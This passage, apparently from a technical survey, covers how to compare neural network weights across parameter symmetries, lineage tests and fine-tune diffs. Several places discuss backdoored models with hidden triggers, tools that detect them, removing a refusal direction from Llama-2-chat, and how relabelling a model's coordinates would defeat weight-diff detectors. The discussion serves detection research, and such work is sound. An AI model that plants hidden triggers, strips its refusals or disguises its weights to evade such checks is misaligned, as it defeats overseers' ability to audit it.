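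Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, deliberately trained networks to use different mechanisms. They added a three-by-three-pixel box to CIFAR-10 images, at a position that depended on the class. A ResNet-18 trained on these images learned to use the box's position, which is easier than recognizing the object. Another, trained on images without boxes, had to use the object. Moving the boxes to random positions greatly reduced the first network's performance but didn't change the second's.

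Lubana and colleagues call two models mechanistically similar if the same changes to the input leave their performance unaffected. By this definition, their two networks are dissimilar, and the straight line between them had a barrier even after activation matching. A curved path of low loss between them was still easy to find, which suggests that such a path is weak evidence of mechanistic similarity.

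They conclude that if two models are not linearly connected after accounting for the architecture's symmetries, their mechanisms must differ. This conclusion depends heavily on which symmetries are accounted for. They considered only permutations and argued that others are unlikely to matter for networks trained with SGD. That may hold for ResNets, but in the image transformers of Theus and colleagues, learned matching with permutations alone left a barrier of 0.45 on CIFAR-10, which a rotation of the residual stream removed. A remaining barrier between transformers is therefore a reason to improve the alignment first. It is evidence of different mechanisms only if it remains after using the best available method, and if that method removes the barrier between models known to be alike.

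### When the barrier disappears

Two models can have a barrier of zero between them and still compute different functions, because the barrier depends only on their loss on the test data. Suppose a base model has a hidden unit that computes ReLU(x − 10) with an outgoing weight of 0, and fine-tuning changes only that weight, to 5. If every test input is below 10, the unit outputs 0 throughout the test, so every mixture of the two models gives the same outputs and the barrier is exactly zero. At x = 12, the fine-tuned model's output is higher by 10. A barrier test could likewise miss a hidden trigger of the kind Barez and colleagues describe.

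Real fine-tunes often fall into this category. Developers fine-tune a model to change its behaviour, and Lubana and colleagues note that ordinary fine-tuning tends to leave it linearly connected to its pretrained starting point. They take this as a warning that if a model learned to rely on a misleading cue during pretraining, it may keep doing so after further training on clean data.

The functions can also differ on the test data itself. Jordan and colleagues trained one network mostly on the first 50 classes of CIFAR-100 and another mostly on the other 50. Each was more accurate on its own half, and the two gave different answers to many test images. After matching and REPAIR, many mixtures still had a lower loss on the full test set than either original. Ainsworth and colleagues had earlier obtained a mixture better than both originals in the same kind of experiment without REPAIR.

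A low barrier also does not mean that the matched units do the same job. At a correlation of 0.4, one unit's activation accounts for only 16% of the variance in its partner's. REPAIR can bring the barrier between such networks close to zero without changing the matched pairs. That is a success for merging, but a researcher would learn very little from it about whether a particular unit in one network has a counterpart in the other.

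Learned matching weakens the inference further because it optimizes the transformation for the same quantity that the test measures. For Pythia-1B, the rotation of the residual stream alone has about 2.1 million free angles, which the optimizer can fit to the text used for matching.

Li and Shen's results hint that this happens. The transformation doesn't change what either Pythia-1B model computes, and both have a WikiText perplexity of about 17.7. Yet after alignment, a mixture with 10% of one model and 90% of the other has a perplexity of 13.0, compared with 23.8 without alignment. Averaging can improve models by itself, as the CIFAR-100 experiments show, but a drop of more than a quarter from mixing in 10% of another model is large. A likely explanation is that training the transformation on WikiText tailored it to that dataset.

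Other tasks support this reading. Li and Shen gave the original and merged models multiple-choice questions that played no part in the matching.

| Pythia-1B | PIQA (everyday physics) | SciQ (science exams) | ARC-Easy (school science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 71.0% | 83.9% | 56.7% |
| Merged without alignment | 54.4% | 35.5% | 29.1% |
| Merged after learned matching | 56.0% | 64.8% | 36.6% |
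| Merged after dual matching | 56.4% | 64.4% | 37.2% |

On PIQA, where guessing gives 50%, the merged model lost more than two thirds of the original's advantage over chance, although its WikiText barrier was only 0.23. Li and Shen attribute the gap to limited training text and the lack of training on such tasks. More varied text might well narrow it, but so far the low WikiText barrier doesn't extend to the rest of what the models can do.

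To make the connectivity test stricter for use in a diff, Lubana and colleagues propose also measuring the loss along the line on altered inputs, for instance with the cue removed or moved. They count two models as mechanistically connected only if no barrier appears on any of these datasets. Their box reader and object reader failed this test along every path the researchers tried. For a language model, the equivalent of the altered inputs would be prompts that target the behaviours of concern and are kept out of the data used for alignment.

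It would also help to run learned matching on two models known to use different mechanisms, such as the box reader and the object reader. If the trained transformation removed the barrier between them too, a low barrier after learned matching would be almost no evidence about whether two models work alike.

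## Canonical forms and invariant quantities

Alignment searches for a transformation between two particular models, so if the search misses a suitable one, the models can appear to compute different functions. Another approach is to compute a canonical form or an invariant for each model separately. A canonical form is the representative that a fixed rule picks from each orbit, so two models that differ only by symmetries end up with the same weights. An invariant is a quantity with the same value everywhere on an orbit, so one can compare it between models without transforming their weights.

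### A rule for each freedom

Two steps are enough to bring networks A and B from the first section to the same canonical form. The first step rescales each unit until its incoming weight and bias together have the same norm as its outgoing weight. The second sorts the units by that norm, largest first. In network A, rescaling turns (1, 0, 2) into (1.41, 0, 1.41) and (−1, 1, 3) into (−1.46, 1.46, 2.06). Network B's units become the same two triples, and sorting puts them in the same order, so there is no need to work out which unit of A corresponds to which unit of B.

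A transformer has more freedoms, and each needs its own rule.

| Freedom | Possible rule |
|---|---|
| Normalization gains | Fold them into the matrices that read from the stream |
| Mean of a LayerNorm stream | Centre the matrices that write to the stream |
| A constant added to every logit | Centre the unembedding matrix |
| Value biases | Move them into the layer's output bias |
| Scale of ReLU units and SwiGLU value branches | Balance incoming and outgoing norms |
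| Order of hidden units and heads | Sort by norm |
| Basis inside a head without RoPE | Use singular vectors |
| Rotation of the stream, once gains are folded | Use the principal axes of the token embeddings |

The rule for heads starts from the singular value decomposition of the OV product, W_O W_V = XΣYᵀ, keeping only the D nonzero singular values. It sets W_O to X and W_V to ΣYᵀ. Any earlier change of basis cancels in the product, so it cannot affect the result. For queries and keys, one can decompose W_QᵀW_K in the same way and put a factor of √Σ in each matrix.

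TransformerLens, an open-source library for studying the internals of language models, implements some of the steps in this list. Its *transformer_lens.weight_processing module* includes functions for folding gains, centring, moving value biases and, as an experimental option, rewriting heads in terms of singular vectors. Centring the unembedding changes the logits but not the probabilities.

Some steps apply only to certain architectures. According to the code in TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/ 77%*, the library skips centring the writing matrices in RMSNorm models, where the stream's mean affects the output. It does not fold gains in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to only a few of many MLP blocks. The singular-vector option raises an error if the model uses RoPE, because attention scores then depend on more than the QK product. None of the functions sorts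 hidden units or fixes the rotation of the stream, so two copies of a model that differ only in the order of their hidden units still have different weights after processing.

Processing only one of two models can create differences between their weights. Earlier versions of TransformerLens folded and centred the weights by default, while the new loader in version 3 keeps the published weights. Someone who loads a base model the old way and its fine-tune the new way would find changes in every matrix that reads from the residual stream, even if fine-tuning had changed nothing. Users of version 3 can switch the old processing on, but TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Compatibility Mode* warns that this overwrites the weights and can be undone only by reloading the model.

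The processed weights also give the same outputs as the originals only up to rounding error. This matters most in mixture-of-experts models, where a tiny error can send a token to a different expert block. In a half-precision test on Mixtral, one such model, the logit errors had a standard deviation of about 0.002. TransformerLens' *Special Cases* suggests skipping the processing for mixture-of-experts models.

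### File formats that reorder weights

Converting a checkpoint from one file format to another can change the weights too. Meta's original Llama code stores the two coordinates of each RoPE plane next to each other, while Hugging Face's Transformers library stores the first coordinates of all the planes, then all the second coordinates. The conversion script therefore reorders the query and key rows of every head and leaves the value and output matrices unchanged (forum thread, *Why llama weight in huggingface need to do permute on wq/wk*). In a head of width 128, only the first and last rows keep their places, so a row-by-row comparison of the two files would mark the other 126 as changed.

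The code that applies the rotations has to change along with the weights, so this reordering is not a parameter symmetry of either program. In llama.cpp, a program for running language models on ordinary computers, one conversion path for 4-bit weights omitted the reordering. This scrambled the heads and the model produced gibberish, according to the fix, *convert : apply Q/K RoPE permutation in NVFP4 repack path*.

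A conversion can also change the scale of the weights. Attention normally divides scores by √D, where D is the head width, before the softmax. MaxText, a library for training language models, has conversion code for Llama 3 that reorders the query weights and multiplies them by √D, which makes them about 11.3 times as large for a head of width 128. Hugging Face's *Dynamic weight loading* describes how the Transformers library can also reshape, split or merge stored matrices while loading them. The simplest precaution is to load both models with the same version of the same code.

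### How sorting creates false differences

Suppose a layer has two units with incoming weights (1, 0) and (0, 0.999), and fine-tuning changes the first to (0.998, 0), a move of 0.002. Sorting the units by norm puts the first unit on top before fine-tuning and the second on top afterwards, so a slot-by-slot comparison subtracts (1, 0) from (0, 0.999) and (0, 0.999) from (0.998, 0). The measured distance is about 2.0, a thousand times the real change.

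Close norms are unavoidable in a wide layer. If 3,072 units have norms spread evenly between 0.5 and 1.5, neighbours in the sorted list differ by about 0.0003. If one unit's norm then falls by 0.1, it drops past about 300 others, each of which moves up one slot. The comparison will show about 300 changed units, although only one has changed.

Any fixed rule for ordering a layer's units must make the listed weights jump somewhere, and the choice of sorting key only determines where. Suppose two units are points in a plane that gradually exchange places without ever touching. The layer ends with the same two points it started with, so the rule must list them in the same order as before. But if the listed weights had changed smoothly throughout, each position in the list would have followed one unit, and the order would now be reversed.

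Singular vectors have the same weakness. Take a head with these two OV products, one before and one after a small change:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Before, row 1 | 1.001 | 0 |
| Before, row 2 | 0 | 0.999 |
| After, row 1 | 1 | 0.001 |
| After, row 2 | 0.001 | 1 |

Each entry has changed by 0.001, and the singular values are 1.001 and 0.999 in both cases. But the singular vectors have rotated by 45 degrees, from the coordinate axes to the diagonals, so the canonical output matrix changes by as much as 0.71 in a single entry. The decomposition also doesn't determine the sign of each pair of singular vectors, and a rule for choosing signs can flip them after a small change in the weights. This instability matters outside diffing too, because several groups use the singular vectors of QK products as coordinates for tracing how heads communicate. *Handling Bias and RoPE in QK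 Attention with a Unified Geometric View* reviews this work.

Sorting and the choice of axes cause trouble, but the other steps are much safer. Centring is a projection, so it never increases the distance between two models. The results of folding gains and balancing norms change smoothly with the weights, as long as no norm is close to zero.

### Using a reference model instead

Aligning the fine-tune to its base avoids the jump in the example. The distance is 0.002 if the two units stay in place and about 2.0 if they are swapped, so the matching keeps them in place. The best match never gives a larger distance than the raw comparison, because leaving every unit in place is one of the options. Weight matching that starts from the existing order never gives a larger distance either, because none of its steps makes the match worse.

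The word "canonicalization" sometimes refers to this kind of alignment. In *DeepWeightFlow*, Gupta, Biggs and colleagues (2026) trained a model, usually on 100 trained networks, to generate weights for new ones. They first aligned all the training examples to a single reference network. A network's aligned form therefore depends on the reference, and because the matching is approximate, two reordered copies of the same network may end up with different aligned forms. The alignment helped when the networks were very large or the generator was small, but made little difference for networks of moderate size.

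Sweeney proved that no rule using only the two models' functions can fix a unique correspondence between their coordinates, so these choices can't be avoided that way. For example, the counterpart of network A's first unit is network B's second unit. Swapping B's units gives a network B′ in which the counterpart is the first unit. B and B′ compute the same function, so a rule that uses only the functions must give the same answer for both, and that answer is wrong for at least one of them.

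In Sweeney's notation, let M(θ₁, θ₂) be the matching and H a symmetry applied to the second model. If the matching depends only on the models' functions, then M(θ₁, θ₂H) = M(θ₁, θ₂). If it follows the change of coordinates correctly, then M(θ₁, θ₂H) = H⁻¹M(θ₁, θ₂). Both equations can hold only if H is the identity.

The proposition excludes a correspondence determined by the function alone. It does not rule out alignment methods, which use weights or hidden activations, or canonical forms, which use weights. Sweeney instead gets a correspondence from the models' history, tracing both back to a shared base checkpoint whose coordinates they inherited.

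### Quantities that symmetries leave alone

Invariants can be compared between networks without first matching their coordinates. For ReLU networks, the simplest invariants are path products, the products of all the weights along one route from input to output. Rescaling a unit multiplies one weight on the route by c and divides the next by c, so the product stays the same. In network A, the path products are 1 · 2 = 2 and −1 · 3 = −3. In network B, they are −4 · 0.75 = −3 and 1 · 2 = 2, the same numbers in a different order.

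Path products alone don't determine the function. The units (1, 0, 2) and (−1, 0, −2) both have the product 2, but at x = 1 the first contributes 2 and the second 0. One also has to record the sign of each incoming weight, which positive rescaling preserves. For a SwiGLU unit, the gate weights and the products of value and outgoing weights together determine the contribution. These products are as sensitive to fine-tuning as the weights, so they are good candidates for a diff.

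The QK and OV products serve the same purpose for attention heads. Rotating the residual stream changes their entries but not their singular values. However, the singular values discard most of the information in each product. In the smallest GPT-2, one head's QK product has 94,208 degrees of freedom but only 64 nonzero singular values.

Two heads with opposite effects can have the same singular values. Suppose one head's OV product is the identity matrix and another's is minus the identity. The first head copies the vector it attends to and the second writes its negative, but every singular value of both matrices is 1. If these were QK products instead, the first head would give higher attention scores to tokens whose vectors point the same way as the attending token's, and the second would give higher scores to tokens whose vectors point the opposite way.

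Rotations of the stream also preserve eigenvalues, and these do distinguish this pair, since they are all 1 in one case and all −1 in the other. But eigenvalues don't distinguish a head that only moves the second coordinate into the first from a head that does nothing, because all the eigenvalues of both are zero.

Singular values are stable under small changes to a matrix. By Weyl's inequality, which Zhang, Xu and Zheng (2025) cite in *SELF*, none can move further than the spectral norm of the change. In the example with the 45-degree turn, they did not move at all. Eigenvalues have no such general guarantee, and a small change to some matrices can shift them a lot.

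### Evidence from lineage tests

Some developers have presented modified copies of open models as their own, so researchers have built tests of whether one model descends from another. Someone copying a model can disguise it with parameter symmetries, so these tests show how well invariants work in practice.

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) describe a test called GhostSpec in *Ghost in the Transformer*. For each layer, they multiply the query and key matrices together, and the value and output matrices together. They keep the largest singular values of each product, rescale them to run from 0 to 1, and compare them between models. The table gives each model's similarity to Llama-2-7B, measured by GhostSpec and by the cosine between raw weights. The GhostSpec formula gives a score slightly below 1 even when the distance between two models is zero.

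| Model compared with Llama-2-7B | Raw weights | GhostSpec |
|---|---|---|
| Rescaled copy | 0.5970 | 0.9761 |
| Permuted copy | 0.3863 | 0.9761 |
| Vicuna-7B, fine-tuned for chat | 0.9986 | 0.9760 |
| Llemma-7B, trained further on mathematics | 0.5052 | 0.9532 |
| Copy with 70% of weights pruned, then retrained | 0.7829 | 0.9653 |
| Sheared-Llama-1.3B, cut down to a smaller size | 0.0000 | 0.8886 |
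| Qwen2.5-7B, unrelated | 0.0000 | 0.0000 |
| OPT-6.7B, unrelated | 0.0000 | 0.5025 |

The permuted copy looks less related to Llama-2 than Llemma does when their raw weights are compared, even though the copy computes the same function as Llama-2 and Llemma had much more training. GhostSpec gives both disguised copies the highest score in the table. OPT is unrelated to Llama-2 but still scores 0.5025, so unrelated models can have fairly similar singular values.

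SELF uses the largest singular values and eigenvalues of the query-key product from a model's first layers. Zhang and colleagues tested it on the Llama-2-7B and Qwen2.5-7B families, including fine-tuned, pruned and quantized models, and report that it eliminated the false positives of earlier tests.

Liu, Ning and colleagues (2026), in *FNF*, compare models by their activations instead. They find 64 groups of stream coordinates that are active together in each model, average each group's activity at each token, and correlate these averages between models. The score is the highest of the 4,096 correlations. It was 0.9493 for Llama-2-7B and its chat version, and 0.9582 for Qwen2.5-7B and its instruction-tuned version. Because one well-matched pair of groups is enough to produce a high score, the score is weak evidence of how much of the two models corresponds.

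Most of the models in these tests use RoPE, so it matters which of the claimed invariants hold there.

| Quantity | Unchanged by symmetries of a RoPE model? | What equal values can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Singular values and eigenvalues of the QK product | Yes, once gains are folded | Different dependence on distance |
| Singular values of the OV product | Yes, once gains are folded | Different directions read and written |
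| FNF activity patterns | Under changes inside heads and permutations, but not in general under sign flips or rotations | Differences outside the best-matched groups |

Zhang and colleagues leave RoPE out of their attention formula and allow any invertible change of query-key basis. Llama-2 uses RoPE, so most of these changes would alter what it computes. The changes that RoPE permits still preserve the QK product. Swapping two of the planes that RoPE rotates in a head also preserves the product but changes the attention scores. With RoPE, two heads can therefore have the same singular values and eigenvalues but compute different attention.

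A bigger gap is that neither formula includes the normalization gains. Suppose a stream has two coordinates with gains 1 and 2, and the QK product is the identity, with singular values 1 and 1. Folding the gains into the query and key matrices multiplies the second row and second column of the product by 2, which gives singular values 4 and 1. A copy whose gains were folded in to prepare it for rotation would therefore have different singular values from the original, so one has to fold the gains in both models before comparing them. In LayerNorm models, one also has to centre the matrices that read from the stream, as TransformerLens does.

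Both methods also sum the products of all the heads in a layer. If fine-tuning changes the QK products of two heads by opposite amounts, the sum stays the same even though both heads now attend differently.

FNF still works with RoPE, because changes inside a head don't affect the residual stream. But it is vulnerable to the sign flips that RMSNorm allows. If a group of two coordinates has activations (3, 2) on one token and (1, 4) on the next, the group's average is 2.5 on both. After flipping the sign of the second coordinate, the averages are 0.5 and −1.5, so a correlation over tokens can change. Liu and colleagues claim robustness only to permutations.

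Activation-based tests can also give unrelated models high similarity scores. In *From Representations to Computational Trajectories*, Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared seven pretrained models with no common ancestor. Every pair scored between 0.61 and 0.80 on a standard measure of activation similarity, even after a correction for small samples. The researchers propose comparing how strongly each layer updates the residual stream and how these updates change with depth.

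If nobody has disguised a model, its inherited coordinates can identify its relatives more precisely than any of these invariants. Sweeney matched the residual stream coordinates of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B with those of possible relatives and counted how many had the same index in both models. All of them did for its true parent, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, compared with 91.5% for a sibling of that parent and 0.2% for a model from the previous Qwen generation. A signed permutation of the stream would erase this evidence but would not change the singular values.

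A good lineage test has to ignore what fine-tuning changes, so it is poorly suited to showing those changes. Wang and colleagues chose the largest singular values partly because earlier work had found that fine-tuning mostly affects directions with small singular values. Vicuna scores 0.9760, almost the same as an exact copy of Llama-2 at 0.9761, although it behaves quite differently from the base model. Finding what fine-tuning changed requires invariants that keep the directions, such as the full QK and OV products in a shared residual stream basis.

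## Comparing the weights of a fine-tuned model with its base

The simplest weight diff subtracts each of the base model's weights from the corresponding weight in the fine-tuned model. The result is meaningful only if units have kept their positions, so that unit 17 of the fine-tuned model still corresponds to unit 17 of the base. Aligning the units first can restore this correspondence where fine-tuning has broken it, but can also mismatch units that already corresponded, so whether to align depends on how often fine-tuning changes units' positions.

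### Fine-tuned models mostly keep their coordinates

Sweeney used activations to match the residual stream coordinates of public base models with those of their descendants, allowing for sign flips. In the instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-0.5B, Llama-3.2-1B and SmolLM2-360M, every coordinate matched the base coordinate with the same index. The same was true of versions of TinyLlama trained further on mathematics and code or on Chinese text. In Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, 1,478 of the 1,536 coordinates (96.2%) matched those with the same index in its base, Qwen2.5-1.5B. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which was fine-tuned from the Math model, the match with Qwen2.5-1.5B was 89.6%.

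A coordinate can keep its index and still behave differently. The median correlation between matched coordinates in Qwen2.5-1.5B and its Math version was only 0.30.

These results come from one author and concern only the residual stream, but other researchers have found the same pattern in weights and hidden units. *Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training* (Wang, 2026) compared eight base models with their instruction-tuned versions. Fine-tuning had changed nearly every stored matrix and vector, yet in every transformer block the average cosine similarity between corresponding weights was about 0.99 or higher. To check that this measure would detect a reordering, Wang shuffled the 8,960 hidden units in one block of Qwen2.5-1.5B. The block's output changed by less than 0.00001, but the cosine similarity between its MLP weights and those of the instruct model fell from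 about 1.000 to 0.002. In three models, shuffling the attention heads of one block lowered the cosine similarity for attention weights from above 0.999 to between 0.07 and 0.15.

Masking experiments also suggest that units with the same number often play similar roles in a base model and its fine-tuned version. *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (2025) identifies three essential units in Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and seven in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. Masking the units with the same numbers in related models, including the base models, raised perplexity from single digits to tens of thousands for Qwen and to millions for Llama. *CRANE* (2026) selected units in Llama-2-7B that matter for a particular language and masked the units with the same numbers in the chat version. Performance in that language often fell in the chat version too, although the effect carried over only partly.

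*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) presents a statistical test for whether two models are related, based on the order of hidden units that a fine-tuned model inherits from its base. The test matches the hidden units of the two models by cosine similarity and measures how strongly the positions of matched units correlate. Random initialization and the usual optimizers treat all hidden units alike, so if the models were trained independently, every matching is equally likely. The probability of any observed correlation under independent training can therefore be calculated exactly. Among 21 models with the Llama-2 architecture, the test detected all 69 related pairs, including pairs with Llemma, which had trained on 750 billion tokens beyond Llama-2.

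The probability in this test can be tiny even if some units have moved. With 11,008 hidden units, as in Llama-2-7B, a correlation of only 0.1 has a probability below 10⁻²⁰ under independence. A diff also requires knowing what share of the units stayed in place.

Extensive further training on code or mathematics seems to have changed the weights of four Qwen2.5 descendants a great deal while leaving the units mostly in place. This would explain why another of Wang's results appears to conflict with Sweeney's. The descendants' average weight cosine was only 0.53 to 0.75, and the loss rose by 6.7 to 7.8 nats on the straight line between Qwen2.5-1.5B and its Coder and Math versions. But a cosine of 0.53 is still far above the 0.002 that shuffling produced.

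So a loss barrier between a base model and its descendant is a poor reason to align them. Sweeney found that every residual stream coordinate of Llama-3.2-1B was still in place in its instruct version, yet Wang measured a rise in loss of about 2.7 nats along the straight line between the two models' weights. Interpolating only the last block raised the loss by about as much.

### When alignment makes a comparison worse

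If the coordinates of the two models already correspond, a perfect alignment changes nothing, but an imperfect one moves some of them. Those moves then appear in the diff as changes in the model.

Sweeney measured the effect of alignment by moving three objects between Qwen2.5-1.5B and its Math version: a low-rank adapter that classifies the sentiment of film reviews, a sparse autoencoder (a learned dictionary that rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few directions), and a steering vector for positive sentiment. The table compares leaving the coordinates unchanged with three alignments fitted to the two models' activations.

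| Test | Left alone | Permutation | Signed permutation | Rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adapter accuracy, Math to base | 0.844 | 0.845 | 0.842 | 0.833 |
| Adapter accuracy, base to Math | 0.654 | 0.650 | 0.649 | 0.653 |
| Dictionary error, base to Math (lower is better) | 0.673 | 0.817 | 0.942 | 1.115 |
| Steering effect, base to Math | 1.176 | 1.133 | 1.144 | 1.342 |
| Steering effect, Math to base | 0.938 | 0.891 | 0.851 | 0.794 |

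Leaving the coordinates unchanged gave the best result in three of the five tests and came within one test example of the best result in the first. Alignment clearly helped only when steering from base to Math.

The fitted alignments harmed the dictionary most. Always predicting the average activation would give an error of 1, and the dictionary's error after the fitted rotation was higher than that. Without alignment, its error was about twice the 0.329 of a dictionary trained directly on the Math model. That gap probably reflects real changes in the model, and the fitted alignments widened it.

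Fitted alignments go wrong because they rely on a limited sample of text. Suppose two coordinates each have a correlation of 0.30 with their true counterpart and 0.27 with the other's counterpart. The correlations add up to 0.60 for the correct match and 0.54 for the swapped one. If sampling errors lower each correct correlation by 0.02 and raise each of the others by 0.02, the swapped match scores higher, at 0.58 to 0.56. Sweeney fitted the match between Qwen2.5-1.5B and the Math model on different amounts of text and compared each result with a fit on 36,010 tokens.

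| Tokens used | Coordinates matched as in the largest fit | Matches with a negative sign |
|---|---|---|
| 39 | 5.7% | 47.3% |
| 1,830 | 73.2% | 12.8% |
| 6,619 | 82.9% | 8.8% |
| 18,032 | 89.4% | 5.9% |
| 27,044 | 93.6% | 4.2% |

Someone who used only 39 tokens would conclude that fine-tuning had reordered nearly all of the stream's coordinates and flipped the signs of almost half. Larger samples still produce errors. In another fit of the same two models, 29 coordinates had negative signs. Thirteen of these matches reappeared with the same partner and sign on different Wikipedia text, but only one reappeared on programming tasks and none on mathematics problems.

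A few alignment errors can hide the real difference between two models' weights. Suppose an alignment misplaces 4% of the rows of a matrix, and the rows are equally long and nearly perpendicular to one another. Each misplaced row adds about twice its squared length to the squared distance, so the apparent change is √0.08, or about 28%, of the matrix's norm. Wang measured an actual distance of about 1.5% between Qwen2.5-7B and its instruct version.

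A better score on the text used for fitting doesn't show that a permutation was needed, so the comparison has to use other text.

### Models with separate pretraining

Coordinates can't be matched by inherited position when two models come from separate pretraining runs. Sweeney looked for coordinates that kept the same partner and sign across different kinds of text, including Wikipedia articles, mathematics problems and programming tasks. Only 28 of 896 coordinates (3.1%) did so between Qwen2-0.5B and Qwen2.5-0.5B, 15 of 1,536 (1.0%) between the 1.5B versions, and 10 of 2,048 (0.5%) between two separately trained TinyLlama models.

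The matches that passed seem to be real but weak. For the ten negative matches between the 0.5B models, Sweeney raised a coordinate in one model, lowered its partner in the other, and compared the resulting changes in the logits. The changes had an average correlation of 0.185. Raising the partner instead gave −0.010, and changing a random coordinate gave 0.022. The signs therefore matter, but the average correlation accounts for only about 3% of the variance.

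Matching the whole residual stream failed. Sweeney fitted maps from Qwen2-1.5B to Qwen2.5-1.5B and used them to predict activations on new text. An R² of 1 is a perfect prediction, and 0 is no better than always predicting the mean. Leaving the coordinates unchanged scored −0.97, the best permutation −0.74 and the best signed permutation −0.72. A rotation scored 0.15 and an unrestricted linear map 0.47. The two models share information but spread it differently over their coordinates, so a coordinate-by-coordinate diff would be mostly meaningless.

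Weight changes from fine-tuning two separately pretrained bases also need to be aligned before they can be compared. Rinaldi and colleagues use this kind of alignment to add the weight change from one fine-tune to a newer base model with different pretraining. They first find a permutation that aligns the old base with the new one, then apply it to the weight change. This works because a permutation P is linear: P(W + ΔW) = PW + PΔW. A comparison made this way can be no more accurate than the alignment of the bases.

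### Planted relabellings

Alignment is essential if someone has relabelled one of the models. Sweeney created such cases by applying known signed permutations to the residual stream. The table shows what happened when Sweeney moved adapters for classifying film reviews from the original model to the relabelled copy.

| How the adapter moved | Accuracy, Qwen2.5-1.5B | Accuracy, TinyLlama-1.1B |
|---|---|---|
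| Not moved (original model) | 0.945 | 0.950 |
| No adapter | 0.525 | 0.740 |
| Copied unchanged | 0.622 | 0.770 |
| Permuted without signs | 0.523 | 0.795 |
| Permuted with signs | 0.944 | 0.950 |

Ignoring the signs reverses about half the columns of an update ΔW to a matrix that reads from the stream. Each reversed column differs from the correct one by twice its length, which adds four times its squared length to the squared error. The total squared error is therefore 2|ΔW|² on average, the same as replacing the update with a perpendicular one of equal size would give.

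Averaging weights also depends on getting the signs right. Sweeney relabelled Llama-2-7B, fine-tuned the copy on code for 50 steps and measured the loss barrier between it and the original. The barrier was 6.14 without alignment, 0.00 with the correct signed permutation, and 7.69 with the permutation but not the signs. The average of a weight w and its counterpart −w is zero, so putting coordinates in the right places with the wrong signs can be worse than leaving them scrambled.

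Ordinary fine-tunes didn't need alignment before averaging. Sweeney fine-tuned two copies of Qwen2.5-0.5B on different tasks and averaged their weights without aligning them, and the resulting model classified 91.2% of news articles correctly. When Sweeney relabelled one copy before averaging, accuracy fell to 27.0%. Matching the activations with signs brought it back to 91.3%.

The relabelled copies also test findings about individual units. Sweeney reran published analyses that locate facts in particular hidden units of BERT and identify a direction for refusing harmful requests in Llama-2-7B-chat. Removing that direction cut refusals from 20 of 20 harmful prompts to 3. After a suitable relabelling, the models' outputs stayed the same apart from rounding, but the lists of BERT's fact units and of the refusal direction's ten largest coordinates shared no entries with the originals. Converting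 the new numbering back to the old restored the lists.

*Targeted Neuron Modulation via Contrastive Pair Search* (2026) listed the 200 most important units for a task in the base and fine-tuned versions of Llama-3.2-1B and found that only 17 to 39 appeared on both lists. The paper concludes that fine-tuning largely replaces individual neurons. Reordering is unlikely to explain the low overlap, because the weights of the two models correspond closely. If the lists cover all 131,072 MLP hidden units, two random lists would share about 0.3 entries, so the overlap is also far above chance. To judge whether the other units lost their roles, one would want to know how much two lists from the same model differ when the prompts change.

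Some diffing tools need the fine-tuned model and its base to share coordinates but don't check that they do. *Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) subtracts the base's weights from the fine-tune's and uses the top singular vectors of the difference to detect new behaviours. On models with a hidden trigger that bypasses their safety training, it stopped up to 100% of attacks with a false positive rate below 1.2%. *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (Goel, Kim and colleagues, 2025) trains an adapter that makes a fine-tuned model describe how fine-tuning changed it. The adapter scored 4.76 out of 5 at naming a topic hidden behind a secret trigger, compared with 1.38 for a method that asked the model 20 ordinary questions.

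Both tools would probably fail on a relabelled fine-tuned model. The raw difference between its weights and the base model's would be about 1.41 times as large as the weights. If fine-tuning had changed the weights by 1.5%, it would account for only about 0.01% of the squared length of that difference, and the top singular vectors would mostly describe the relabelling. The adapter that describes changes would be in the wrong coordinates, like the film-review adapters that Sweeney copied unchanged.

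### Low-rank adapters

A low-rank adapter's update is the product BA of two thin matrices, usually multiplied by a constant, and the factors can change while the product stays the same. For example, a rank-1 adapter with the column B = (2, 4) and the row A = (1, 3) has a product with rows (2, 6) and (4, 12). An adapter with the column (−1, −2) and the row (−2, −6) has the same product. The cosine similarity between the two columns is −1, as is the cosine similarity between the two rows, even though the updates are identical. Averaging the factors gives (0.5, 1) and (−0.5, −1.5), whose product is the original update multiplied by −1/8.

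One should therefore compare the products. Kawamoto, Watanabe and Kera (2026), in *Backbone-Specific LoRA Geometry*, give a formula that does so without computing the full matrices:

⟨B₁A₁, B₂A₂⟩ = tr[(B₁ᵀB₂)(A₂A₁ᵀ)].

The trace, tr, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. For two adapters of rank 16, both matrices in parentheses are 16 × 16, however large the model is. If the adapters use different constants, the result also needs to be multiplied by both constants.

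Another option is a canonical form, such as the singular value decomposition of the product, which *W2T* (Han, Neri and colleagues, 2026) uses. Computing it from the factors takes little computation. For an adapter of rank r, one writes B and Aᵀ each as a matrix with orthonormal columns times an r × r matrix, and then only has to decompose an r × r product. The singular vectors can be as unstable here as in attention heads. *Learning on LoRAs* (2024) instead builds networks that take adapters as input and give the same output however the update is split into factors.

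Comparing products removes differences between factors that leave the update unchanged, but two training runs can still produce quite different updates. Kawamoto and colleagues trained adapters on seven versions of CLIP, a model that relates images to text, for eight classification tasks with three runs each. The average cosine between updates from different runs was 0.424 for the same model and task, 0.014 for different tasks on the same model, and about 0.0002 for different models on the same task. At a cosine of 0.424, two updates of equal norm are separated by about 1.07 times that norm. A difference between adapters for different tasks therefore needs to be compared with the differences between repeated runs on the same task.

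The weight change can differ from the adapter's product BA. Li and colleagues describe methods such as PiSSA that start with a nonzero product B₀A₀ and subtract it from the frozen weights, so the model is initially unchanged. The change from the base is then BA − B₀A₀, which can have twice the adapter's rank. Using BA alone would give a nonzero change even before training starts. QLoRA adds its adapter to a rounded copy of the base, so the resulting model differs from the published base by BA plus the rounding error, which usually has a higher rank than the adapter.

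If someone has relabelled the base model's stream, the adapter has to change too. Sweeney's rule transforms only A for a matrix that reads from the stream, and only B for a matrix that writes to it.

### A procedure for weight diffs

For two models with the same architecture, these results suggest the following order of work:

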